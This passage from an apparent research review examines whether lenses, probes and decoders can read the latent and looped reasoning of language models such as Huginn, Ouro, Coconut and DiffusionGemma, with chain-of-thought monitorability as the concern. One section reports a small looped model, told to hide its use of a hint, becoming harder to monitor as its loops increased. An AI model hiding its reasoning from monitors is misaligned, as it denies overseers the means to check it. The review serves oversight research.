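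Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption, but this is less certain than the main result. When the disruption used zeros, the final model kept 9 of its 58 legal moves and the earlier model kept 1 of 48, but both lost about the same number (49 and 47). All the results come from a single training run.

Kshirsagar also tried to read the latent thoughts with a Jacobian lens, which resembles a tuned lens but estimates how changes in a middle layer affect the last one. On the model's written chess reasoning, the Jacobian lens at layer 28 identified the piece the model was about to name 94 percent of the time, while the plain logit lens almost never did. On the latent thoughts, its output was mostly nonsense and was similar for different boards.

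The thoughts were nearly the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning. The small remaining differences could still carry some information about the board, but the substitution test suggests that the model doesn't use any.

### Why an unused thought can't test the hypothesis

In the chess result, the model's thoughts were just as uniform before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only from written explanations, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning made them unreadable. If a model ignores its thoughts, they need not contain anything, whatever their origin, and a lens that finds nothing in them may be working correctly.

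A readable result would be no more helpful, because any sensible chess pieces in the thoughts might be left over from the written explanations. To test whether reward makes thoughts harder to read, researchers need thoughts that the model uses and that reward has changed.

The second condition is also hard to meet. In Kshirsagar's main experiment, the reward directly trained only the text after the thoughts, so the thoughts could change only through changes to the weights they share with the text. In a variant that let the reward affect the thoughts directly, each thought was a token sampled from the model's top 20 candidates, so the thoughts were words by design. This variant reached only 50 percent legal moves.

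Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, report more use of latent thoughts in Switch, a maths model based on Qwen3-8B. Switch writes most of its reasoning in words but can emit one special token to start a block of latent thoughts and another to end it. Supervised training first replaced parts of written solutions with latent thoughts, and then GRPO rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 66.7 to 79.3 percent with GRPO.

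Yang and colleagues tested the thoughts on problems that the final model had solved using them. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 33.3 percent when they replaced the thoughts with zeros, to 81.0 percent when they skipped the thoughts, and to 90.5 percent when they substituted random vectors of the same length. They conclude that the thoughts carry out computation specific to the problem.

That is hard to reconcile with the result for random vectors, which contain no information about the problem but still preserved nine in ten correct answers. The test also included only problems the model had answered correctly, so any disturbance could only lower the score. The sample may also have been tiny, since all three percentages are consistent with 21 problems. If so, the random vectors changed only two answers.

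At every thought, the logit lens ranked the token that ends the block first. At the first thought, the less likely candidates were sometimes related to the problem, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" for a trigonometry question. Yang and colleagues warn that these readings don't faithfully reconstruct the reasoning. They also trained linear probes to predict when the model would start a latent block. The probes were 91.9 percent accurate before reinforcement learning and 88.4 percent after it, so a refitted probe can still detect the decision to start thinking in vectors. However, these probes used activations on ordinary text, not on the thoughts.

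As in the chess study, the reward did not train the thoughts directly. Yang and colleagues say the earlier supervised stage influenced the thoughts most. We can therefore learn little from Switch about what thoughts shaped by reward would look like, even if it does use its thoughts.

Some methods do reward the thoughts directly but also reward them for being readable. Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, train a separate decoder to turn each latent thought into a written equation. During reinforcement learning they multiply the reward for a correct answer by

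1 + 0.1 × (share of decoded results that reappear later)

For instance, the thoughts might decode to 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16 when the answer is 24. The 8 reappears in the second equation but the 16 doesn't reappear, so the share is one half. Adding the missing step, 8 + 16 = 24, would raise the share to 1. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 45.8 to 47.7 percent in a version of Llama-3.2-1B.

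This shows that developers can combine rewards with pressure towards readable thoughts. But the decoder becomes less trustworthy as a monitor, like a probe that developers train against. The equations could be consistent with each other without being what the model used to reach its answer.

### Less guidance from written steps

If it is hard to train thoughts by reward alone, another approach is to study models trained with less guidance from written reasoning. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They class Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because nothing in the training specifies what each thought should contain. The other two are strongly supervised. SIM-CoT trains a decoder to recover a written step from each thought, and CoLaR trains each thought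 to match an average of several written tokens.

When Cui and colleagues had the models answer without latent thoughts, CODI on Llama still solved around 30 percent of GSM8K problems, while CoLaR solved almost none. On logic puzzles, the other three methods did about as well with no thoughts as with all of them, but CoLaR fell to roughly 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

They also added noise to the last thought, with a standard deviation of 100 in each coordinate. On Llama, this noise is about 100 times as long as a typical thought, so little of the original could survive. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K fell from about 34 to about 20 percent. The same noise on the last token of written reasoning reduced accuracy to almost zero.

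These tests suggest that models use their thoughts less when the written steps guide them less. Stronger guidance also had a drawback, because the thoughts then represented fewer alternative steps at once. But the methods differ in other ways, and even the weakly supervised ones trained models on written solutions.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2 to produce latent thoughts and then an answer, without any written steps and with a loss on the answer alone. Training a model to reproduce the correct answer isn't reinforcement learning, but it gives the latent thoughts equally little guidance. As in Hao and colleagues' similar test of Coconut, the model did no better than one trained to answer directly.

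The first thought received most of the training signal, and the later ones received very little. During training, the thoughts moved away from the region of activation space that written reasoning occupies. This looks like what the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence for the movement is a two-dimensional plot. The thoughts also brought no benefit, so they may have drifted because there was no pressure on them to be useful.

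Chen and colleagues also trained a single decoder to recover written steps from the thoughts of models trained in different ways. The models whose steps it recovered more fully were also more accurate. In the models tested so far, thoughts that are hard to read also tend not to help much. This is somewhat reassuring about current systems, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the hypothesis concerns models whose thoughts are both useful and unreadable.

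### Why language models don't start from rewards

Starting from random weights would remove the influence of text entirely, but a reward teaches nothing until the model sometimes succeeds. GRPO computes how much to reinforce each attempt as

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If the attempts in the group all fail or all succeed, each reward equals the average, so every numerator is zero and there is nothing to reinforce.

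Suppose a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time. The chance that a group of four attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or 59 percent, so most groups are informative. Suppose instead that a network with random weights chooses uniformly from 50,000 tokens, and the correct response is only two tokens long, "24" followed by a token that ends the answer. Each attempt has a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of success, so about one group in 600 million would contain a correct answer.

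Pretraining avoids this problem because every token in the text provides a correction. Games avoid it because two players who move at random will still finish some games with a winner, and a puzzle can give small rewards for partial progress. A network that can't read gets no such help when it is asked a question in English.

### Probes on networks that never saw text

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights and the rules of the game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network had learned concepts that human players use. They took their labels from Stockfish's formulas for things like king safety and mobility, and from simple questions such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained sparse linear probes to predict these labels from the network's activations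 at different layers and stages of training.

Many of the concepts became much easier for probes to predict from AlphaZero's activations as the network improved, even though it hadn't learned them from human games. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero used the concepts to choose its moves.

Bush and colleagues (2025) added the causal test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The agent had three recurrent layers, which ran three times before each move, and each layer held 32 numbers for every square.

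For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers for that square, so they needed 160 weights, plus offsets. They did much better than probes trained on the picture of the puzzle, which suggests that the agent had worked out a plan. The plans also became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait before its first move.

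They then added the probes' directions to the agent's activations so that the activations represented a different plan. In puzzles with a short and a long route, this could make the agent take the long one, which showed that the agent used what the probes had detected.

These results count against the idea that training on reward alone puts a network's concepts out of reach of linear tools. But both networks keep a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers knew where to look, and both tasks have well-known concepts to test. Researchers wouldn't have these advantages with latent thoughts.

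The logit lens doesn't carry over so easily. It needs an unembedding matrix, which a network that never produces text doesn't have. Researchers can apply the network's output step to a middle layer instead, but AlphaZero's output is a score for each of 4,672 possible moves and an estimate of who will win. Such a lens might show which move the network favours at each layer, but it couldn't show a concept like "king safety", even if a probe could.

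### What a probe for a human concept leaves unseen

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has labeled. Each layer of AlphaZero produces 16,384 numbers for a position, and a linear probe measures a single direction among them. A hundred successful probes would show that the network represents a hundred human concepts, but the other directions could still encode things nobody thought to label.

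A model's concept can also be close to a human one without matching it. When McGrath and colleagues used a probe on AlphaZero to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position, a cluster of large errors came from positions where a queen could be captured on the next move. Stockfish's formula counted the queen as still on the board, while AlphaZero had apparently taken its likely loss into account. Someone who looked only at the probe's average accuracy could have missed this difference.

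In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. They searched for directions in its activations that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones, and discarded those that already seemed to be present in human games. To test whether the remaining directions were meaningful, they showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind.

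Researchers can therefore find, and even teach, some concepts that have no human name. But this took a strong network to generate examples, a way to tell good moves from bad ones, and some of the world's best players as students. An overseer trying to understand a language model's latent thoughts about an open-ended task may have none of these.

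## Do the lenses work on looped models pretrained from scratch?

Nearly all the latent-reasoning language models discussed so far started from the weights of an ordinary text model, which may be why lenses could read some of their latent reasoning. But researchers have pretrained several looped models from random weights, so these models learned to predict text and to compute in repeated passes at the same time. Lenses can read a lot in Huginn and Ouro, the two best-studied of these models, but each lens works only at certain points in the loop, and those points differ between the two designs.

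The question may already matter for widely used models. According to the LessWrong commentary *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a small amount of looping. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found no evidence that the written reasoning of looped models is systematically harder to monitor than that of other models of similar size or depth. But when they told a small Ouro model to hide its use of a hint and raised the number of loops from four to eight, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent. If loops let models leave more of their reasoning out of the text, overseers will need tools that can interpret what happens inside the loops.

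### Two ways to build a loop

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. It consists of two input layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two output layers called the coda. Its state z starts as random noise, and the result e of the input layers enters again at every pass. With R for the repeated block and C for the coda,

z₀ = noise

zₜ₊₁ = R(zₜ, e)

logits = N(C(z at the last pass)) U

Ouro, from ByteDance, repeats its whole stack and has no separate input or output layers:

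z₀ = the tokens' starting vectors

zₜ₊₁ = R(zₜ)

logits = N(z at the last pass) U

Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total depth of 192 layers. Huginn can run any number of passes, called recurrences. With 16 of them, it has a depth of 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

Ouro's training loss also scores a prediction at the end of every loop, while Huginn's scores only the prediction after the coda. However, Huginn's developers randomly varied the number of recurrences during training, with an average of 32, so the coda had to work after both short and long runs.

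Huginn and Ouro both learned from scratch by predicting text, so that part of their origin can't explain the differences between them, although other parts might. According to *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026), Huginn trained on 800 billion tokens and Ouro on 7.7 trillion. Huginn also normalises the residual stream itself after each attention or MLP step, so its stream isn't the simple running sum that motivates the logit lens. Ouro normalises only what each step adds.

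### Two lenses that disagree about Huginn

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether Huginn works through arithmetic step by step in its loop. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer immediately. They then read the activations at the last token of the prompt after every layer, using the logit lens and a second lens that first runs the model's own output layers:

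coda lens(h) = N(C(N(h))) U

Which lens worked depended on the layer. Across 100 problems, the logit lens mostly gave numbers after the first three layers of the repeated block but almost never after the fourth. The coda lens gave numbers nearly every time after the fourth layer and almost never after the first two. These are typical top-five readings:

| Layer of the repeated block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
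|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The coda lens shows that Huginn's states contain the numbers in another format. Someone who used only the logit lens, and only at the end of each recurrence, would have missed them and concluded that the states were alien.

It is unsurprising that the coda works after the fourth layer, because that is the only place Huginn uses it. Applying it after the fifth recurrence gives roughly the answer Huginn would have given if it had stopped there, and Huginn was trained with random stopping points. It is more surprising that the logit lens works on the earlier layers, because training never directly connected them to the unembedding matrix.

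To look for reasoning steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If Huginn solved 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, 6 should rise in the lens's ranking before 7. Instead, both rose quickly during the first few recurrences, and the final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. In most examples, the order reversed at around the sixth recurrence. This might reflect some kind of checking, but the researchers did not investigate it further.

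This is weak evidence both for latent reasoning steps and against the lenses. Huginn solved only 19 percent of the arithmetic problems. Random guessing would get a one-digit answer right one time in ten, so some of the 67 correct answers may have been luck. Without written reasoning, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1 percent with four recurrences to 4.9 percent with 32, then stopped improving. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9 percent under strict marking. If Huginn rarely carries out the steps, even a perfect lens would rarely find them. Lu and colleagues also used an easy baseline. They compared the two results with the word "the", which almost any digit should outrank in an arithmetic problem.

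### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 and Kshirsagar tried on chess, calculates its map from the model itself instead of learning it as a tuned lens does. It measures how a small change in each coordinate of an activation h changes each coordinate of a later, target activation, and averages these effects over many tokens and prompts:

J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h

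Jacobian lens(h) = N(hJ) U

If the later layers of the toy model described earlier undo its quarter turn, J is exactly the rotation that undoes the turn, and the lens gives the right number.

The averaging can also hide information from the lens. If the later layers rotated the space 90 degrees clockwise on half the prompts and 90 degrees anticlockwise on the other half, the rotations would cancel out. J would be zero and the lens would show nothing, even though every prompt's information had survived. Real models behave somewhat like this over long distances, so the Jacobian lens works best when the target is nearby. It also can't detect information that has no effect on the target, such as a word the model is holding for later.

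In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Ouro-2.6B, to Huginn with 16 recurrences, and to Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. They treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer and fitted J on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. A single lens aimed at the final output failed on both looped models. In Ouro's first three loops, for instance, it showed mostly punctuation. So they fitted several lenses, each aimed at the end of a particular loop or recurrence.

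### Ouro's loop ends and the gaps between them

The plain logit lens is enough for Ouro at the end of a loop, but it did badly in the middle of one. On Wikipedia text, the lens's top token at the ends of the first three loops matched the model's final prediction 60 to 92 percent of the time, with the highest agreement at the third loop. On eight chat prompts, the lens gave the token that Ouro wrote next 64 to 71 percent of the time at the loop ends, but only 1 to 7 percent of the time in the middle of a loop.

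The Jacobian lens could decode the middle layers. For the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", it showed words such as "boots" and "shoe" in the first loop, then "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt, from the second loop onward. For 47 + 38, it showed "eighty" at the end of the second loop, but the full answer became stable in the middle layers only in the fourth loop.

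"Italy" was readable in both the second and third loops of Ouro, but the Jacobian lens didn't preserve it from one to the other. When Wang and Reid mapped a second-loop activation to the third loop, the part representing "Italy" was only about a tenth as strong as in the actual third-loop activation, and it no longer stood out from unrelated concepts. Distance alone doesn't explain the loss, because a map across 39 layers of Qwen preserved "Italy" even though its result was less similar overall to the target activation than Ouro's was. Wang and Reid conclude that each Ouro loop turns its concepts into something close to an output token, and that the next loop rebuilds them.

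Interventions partly support this. In 192 trials, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in Ouro's middle layers and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38 percent of trials when they replaced the concept in loops two to four, but in only 21 percent when they replaced it in loop two alone. When the loop-two replacement failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that loop and 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

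Ouro's later loops still rely on some information from the second loop. Erasing one concept's direction in loop two left all 42 correct answers intact, but erasing the ten directions that best described each activation left only 6 correct. Erasing ten random tokens' directions did little damage. "Lost at the boundary" is therefore accurate for what an average linear map can follow, but it overstates what the model loses.

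As in Liang and Pan's experiments, editing only one place can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use a concept, here because a later loop restores the concept.

### Why Huginn's concepts stay readable

Each of Huginn's Jacobian lenses worked only within about two recurrences of its target, but with a series of them, Wang and Reid could follow a concept through the whole run. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third recurrence and stayed readable through the sixteenth.

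Corresponding lens maps fitted to the 8th and 12th recurrences had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so a researcher could fit a lens at one recurrence and use it unchanged at another. This frozen transfer within a single model works because every recurrence applies the same weights to a state in the same format.

Huginn seems to keep recomputing "Tokyo" from the prompt rather than computing it once and storing it. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying e from the eighth recurrence onward, the median rank of the answers they were tracking fell from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they replaced e with the e of a different prompt, even as late as the twelfth recurrence, the final output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. A reading that persists for 16 recurrences is therefore not evidence that the model reasoned for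 16 steps, or even that it stored the concept.

The Jacobian lens's directions had a causal role in both models. Erasing the direction for the concept a question was about changed 29 percent of Ouro's correct answers and 39 percent of Huginn's, while erasing the direction for an unrelated word never changed an answer.

### Are Ouro's loop ends readable because of their training?

Wang and Reid attribute the logit lens's success on Ouro to the training loss, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the state at the end of every loop. The pattern within each loop fits this well, since readability jumps at the loop ends and is low between them. If they are right, the lens works because training made those states decodable, and the model's origin matters only through the choice of loss.

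But Ouro's architecture might produce a similar pattern without the loss. Its first layer receives tokens' starting vectors on the first loop and the previous loop's output on later loops. Processing both with the same weights could push each loop's output towards a token-like format.

Huginn complicates the explanation further because it has no loss inside the loop, yet on the same chat prompts the logit lens gave its next token 15 to 25 percent of the time at nearly every depth, more often than in the middle of Ouro's loops or Qwen's stack. Wang and Reid suggest that random stopping points had an effect similar to Ouro's losses. That would explain why the coda lens works at the end of each recurrence. It explains the logit lens results less completely, because in Huginn the coda always comes between the loop and the unembedding matrix.

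The two studies of Huginn also disagree about where the logit lens works best. Wang and Reid found that it gave the correct next token the highest probability at the last layer of each recurrence, where Lu and colleagues found its output unintelligible. The studies used different prompts and measures, but this may not explain the disagreement.

Wang and Reid acknowledge that comparing one model of each kind can't separate the effects of the loss, the repeated input and the rest of the training. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) ran a more controlled test, training looped models in matched pairs. In all eight configurations, a loss on every loop, with a separate readout for each depth, made facts nearly as readable after the first loop as after the last. This supports the explanation based on the loss, although the models were tiny and Ouro uses one readout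 for all its loops. Facts also became readable earlier in looped models than in ordinary models of the same total depth, so looping may help as well.

Researchers could run a similar test at a larger scale. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) pretrained both designs from scratch with 730 million parameters and the same 336 billion tokens. They also changed the loop's position, the repeated input and the starting state one at a time. The Huginn design did better on all ten benchmarks they used to compare the models' abilities. Applying the lenses to such a series of models would show which design choice changes what the lenses can read.

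### Probes on loop states

Refitted linear probes can read Ouro's states at many more points than the logit lens can. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran finished answers to the same question through Ouro and trained probes to pick the best one. Guessing would succeed 28 percent of the time. Probes at layer 8 succeeded 40 percent of the time in the first loop, 56 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The first-loop result is weaker than it looks, because a probe trained on shuffled labels did only 6 percentage points worse.

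Kirin then moved probes between loops without changing them. On the fourth loop, probes trained on the first loop did 11 to 21 points worse than probes trained on the fourth. In the reverse test, probes trained on the fourth loop did about as well on the first loop as probes trained there, except at layer 8, where they lost about 5 points. This suggests that the larger drop doesn't come from a change of coordinates between loops. The first loop probably represents the property weakly but in much the same direction, so a probe trained there estimates the direction poorly.

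This is compatible with the loss of "Italy" between loops. A probe moved from layer 8 in one loop to layer 8 in another only needs the format at that layer to stay the same, whereas a Jacobian lens that crosses the loop boundary has to approximate all the computation in between with one linear map.

Kirin's main model also provides some evidence about whether rewarding latent computation makes it harder to probe. The model's developers started with a version of Ouro fine-tuned for reasoning and trained it further with a reinforcement learning method that rewards the series of latent states across the loops. Probes trained on the resulting model worked unchanged on the earlier reasoning model and the original base model, scoring within 3 points of probes trained on those models. So in this case, rewarding latent computation did not make it unreadable to the kind of probe that works on the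 older models. But all three models share starting weights, and Kirin didn't measure how far the rewards had moved the activations. The probes also detected the quality of a finished answer, which is easier to detect than an unwritten reasoning step.

Probes can also predict whether a model will answer correctly, but it is harder to tell what they are detecting. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) started Huginn from different random noise so that it sometimes solved a problem and sometimes failed. In plots, for a given problem, the states that led to correct answers were grouped more tightly than those that led to wrong ones. A small classifier given the series of states predicted correctness with an AUC close to 1.0 on simple maths problems and about 0.8 on programming.

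That classifier was not a linear probe, so its success doesn't show that linear tools would be enough. It could also have done well across different problems by recognising the easy ones. Its input included the states for every token of the answer, so it may have been classifying the finished answer rather than the reasoning behind it.

Kirin's controls show that simpler methods can match a probe. A linear probe on the first 48 tokens of Ouro's written reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted correctness on logic questions with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a new set of questions, the probe scored 0.683, but a simple baseline scored 0.681 by combining token confidence with facts such as the question's length and difficulty. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant.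 The probe ranked the right answer higher 74 percent of the time, and a classifier that only counted words in the visible text did so 75 percent of the time. The probe detected a real signal, but an overseer could have learned much of the same information by reading the text.

Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing* gives an extreme example. A looped model with 2.3 million parameters was trained by reinforcement learning on a task whose input leaked the reward. Probes at every loop had an AUC of 1.0. Probes on the model before reinforcement learning, and on the input vectors before any loop had run, also had an AUC of 1.0.

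### Models converted to loops

Developers can also turn an ordinary pretrained model into a looped one. Comparing converted models with looped models pretrained from scratch helps separate the effects of origin from those of design. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) studied eight looped models, including two converted ones. They applied each model's own output path after every pass instead of training probes.

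They measured how many of the tokens in the model's answer had already reached their final top prediction after one pass. They also added random noise to the state at the start of the loop:

| Model | Origin | Prompt supplied again at every pass? | Answer tokens settled after one pass | Effect of strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro (four versions) | From scratch | No | 76–89% | Broken or unrelated text |
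| LoopUS | Converted from Qwen3-1.7B | No | 33% | Broken or unrelated text |
| Parcae | From scratch | Yes | 76–89% | Little change |
| Huginn | From scratch | Yes | 33% | Little change |
| Rec-OLMo | Converted from OLMo 2 | Yes | 76–89% | Little change |

The effect of noise depended entirely on whether the model received the prompt again, not on origin. The models' designs almost guarantee this, since models such as Huginn start from noise anyway, while in Ouro the noise damages the only copy of the prompt at that position. Neither origin nor the repeated prompt predicted how early the tokens settled. In LoopUS, 96 percent had settled after two passes, while Huginn took 8 to 11 passes to reach 90 percent.

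Olszowiec and colleagues did not test a converted Llama model, but they cite a study of one by Blayney and colleagues. In that study, the state after each layer of the repeated block settled towards its own fixed point in both Huginn and the converted Llama, but not in Ouro. Huginn therefore behaved more like the converted Llama than like Ouro, even though Huginn and Ouro were both pretrained from scratch. Separate fixed points might explain why Huginn's layers need different lenses at every recurrence. But this result concerns how the states move, and the lenses could still work differently on Huginn and the converted Llama.

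The early settling also limits what readings between passes can reveal. If most tokens are final after one pass, applying the output path to later passes mostly shows the same token again. The top prediction changed almost equally often on harder and easier maths problems. Wang and Reid found that harder questions took more loops to settle, but they used a few hand-picked questions with an unstated intermediate concept. Most tokens in a written maths solution are easy to predict, so averaging over all of them could hide the few that need several loops.

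### DiffusionGemma and learned text decoders

DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google DeepMind, also repeats its computation, but on many tokens at once. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 steps. However, it wasn't pretrained from scratch. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, its developers fine-tuned Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model that had already been post-trained, to revise a canvas.

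Each step passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a mixture of token vectors like the one Butt and colleagues used, but without the noise. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find which tokens in the mixture mattered. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those above 3 percent probability. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85 percent of the tokens above that threshold matched or resembled a final token at the same position or nearby.

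The readings can matter even when the final text looks complete. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text no longer contained the 3.

This is good evidence that a person can read most of what passes between steps, but the design made that likely because the vectors are mixtures of vocabulary tokens. Engels and colleagues struggled to get the logit lens to work well on the intermediate layers within steps. They don't know why, and suggest trying a tuned lens. As with Ouro, the logit lens worked where the model's design or training tied its states to the vocabulary, and did poorly on the layers in between.

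Engels and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models with other designs, or after extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. This is close to Cywinski and colleagues' concern about alien representations, and DiffusionGemma doesn't test it either.

If simple lenses stop working, Engels and colleagues would turn to tools that translate activations into ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words and tries to rebuild the activation from the description. An activation oracle is a language model trained to explain another model's activations. Both could express more than a lens that outputs single tokens. When Ouro answered a riddle about Italy's old currency, both "Italy" and "euro" appeared in the lens's readings. A sentence, unlike a list of tokens, could express that the model is considering the euro and will reject it.

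The extra freedom of a learned decoder also makes its errors harder to spot. When a logit lens fails, it often produces obvious nonsense, such as "friendships" in an arithmetic problem, but a language model can produce a plausible description that is wrong. A learned decoder also has fitted weights, so it could fail on a new model for the same reasons as a frozen probe or SAE. Researchers would still need to check its descriptions by intervening on the activations.

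## What do comparisons with matched and untrained models show?

Huginn and Ouro differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of origin. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, came closer to a direct test by applying the same readouts to models with no training in latent reasoning, a model fine-tuned for it, and models trained on it from scratch. The results differed by origin, but they also changed with the number of layers. Other researchers have run interpretability tools on control models, some with random weights, and often found much the same patterns as in the models of interest, so a readable result is weaker evidence than it seems.

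### Several next steps in one state

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define reasoning in superposition as encoding a distribution over several possible next steps in a single hidden state. (In work on SAEs, "superposition" means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.) In one of their logic puzzles, every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. A model that reasons in writing has to name either "wug" or "zug" next. A latent thought could hold both, perhaps with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model could follow both paths at once.

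To look for this, they applied the logit lens and computed the entropy of its output:

H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.67 for the split between "wug" and "zug". Their definition of superposition allows a state to encode its candidates in any form, but the logit lens detects only candidates that line up with tokens in the vocabulary. Low entropy therefore doesn't rule out every kind of superposition.

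### Mixed tokens in models that learned from text

Soft Thinking, which requires no training, feeds the model mixtures of token vectors like those Butt and colleagues used, but without the noise. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried it on 500 competition maths problems with QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in writing. The entropy at each of five layers was almost the same as when the model reasoned in ordinary tokens, and it fell close to zero at the last layer.

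The two runs could have contained different reasoning, so the researchers also replaced one mixture at a time with its most likely token. The activations before and after the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. When the model's probability was split between tokens, the candidates were typically prepositions or punctuation marks, not different ways to solve the problem.

However, the mixtures had little superposition to begin with, since their average entropy was only 0.18, about the same as for a mixture of 95.5 percent one token and 4.5 percent another. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore tested Qwen2-1.5B on equal mixtures of random tokens. Entropy still dropped sharply in the last layers, but it stayed high in a copy of the model with random weights. They conclude that training a model to predict the next token makes it commit to a single token.

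The drop in the pretrained model supports this, but the comparison with random weights is weaker evidence than it seems. A network with random weights usually gives nearly uniform predictions whatever its input, so its high entropy doesn't show that it preserved the mixture. The drop also comes late, so earlier layers could still use several candidates before the model produces an output. In a separate test, QwQ-32B solved 94.0 percent of the problems when it gave equal weight to up to three tokens, compared with 97.1 percent with ordinary tokens. The model can evidently tolerate real mixtures, even if it doesn't benefit from them.

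### Coconut, fine-tuned and from scratch

The fine-tuned model was GPT-2 trained with Coconut, which replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts in stages. It scored 99.0 percent on the logic puzzles with its six latent thoughts and 96.6 percent with none. This is consistent with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that such models barely need their latent thoughts on this task.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the unembedding to each thought and sorted the puzzle's categories into four groups: the correct next step, wrong neighbours, the final answer, and everything else. In the model that reasoned in writing, the correct next step came first and the final answer took over at the end, whereas in Coconut the final answer dominated from the start. Coconut seems to have computed the answer while processing the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

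They rescaled the probabilities of the puzzle's categories to add up to 1, which can make a weak signal look decisive. In examples from another GPT-2 Coconut model trained on these puzzles, Aswal and colleagues found that the top token at every thought was the marker that precedes the answer.

There were exceptions on 17 of 500 puzzles, where Coconut was right with its thoughts and wrong without them. In these cases the final answer had only about 25 to 35 percent of the rescaled probability, so the thoughts may have helped when the model had not already found the answer.

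The models trained from scratch gave a different picture. A two-layer model assigned most of the probability to the correct next step but left a substantial share for its neighbours, and the distribution shifted from thought to thought. It also needed its thoughts, at least by the test of removing them:

| Model | Accuracy with latent thoughts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, 12 layers | 99.0% | 96.6% |
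| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 80.7% | 62.8% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 61.6% | 63.0% |

Removing the thoughts from the two-layer model may exaggerate how much it depends on them. It was trained to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, it may therefore name a category near the start of the path. This could explain why it scores only 13.8 percent, when guessing would score 50 percent if the simplified puzzles still offer two answers. But the deeper models had the same training and did much better without thoughts, so this training can't be the whole explanation.

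The probability could also be spread out because two layers are not enough to compute which neighbour leads to the answer. A model that cannot identify the next step will spread its probability over the candidates, whether or not it goes on to explore them all. To distinguish uncertainty from exploration, researchers could remove one candidate from a thought and check whether the model stops following the paths that run through it.

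### Depth mattered within one origin

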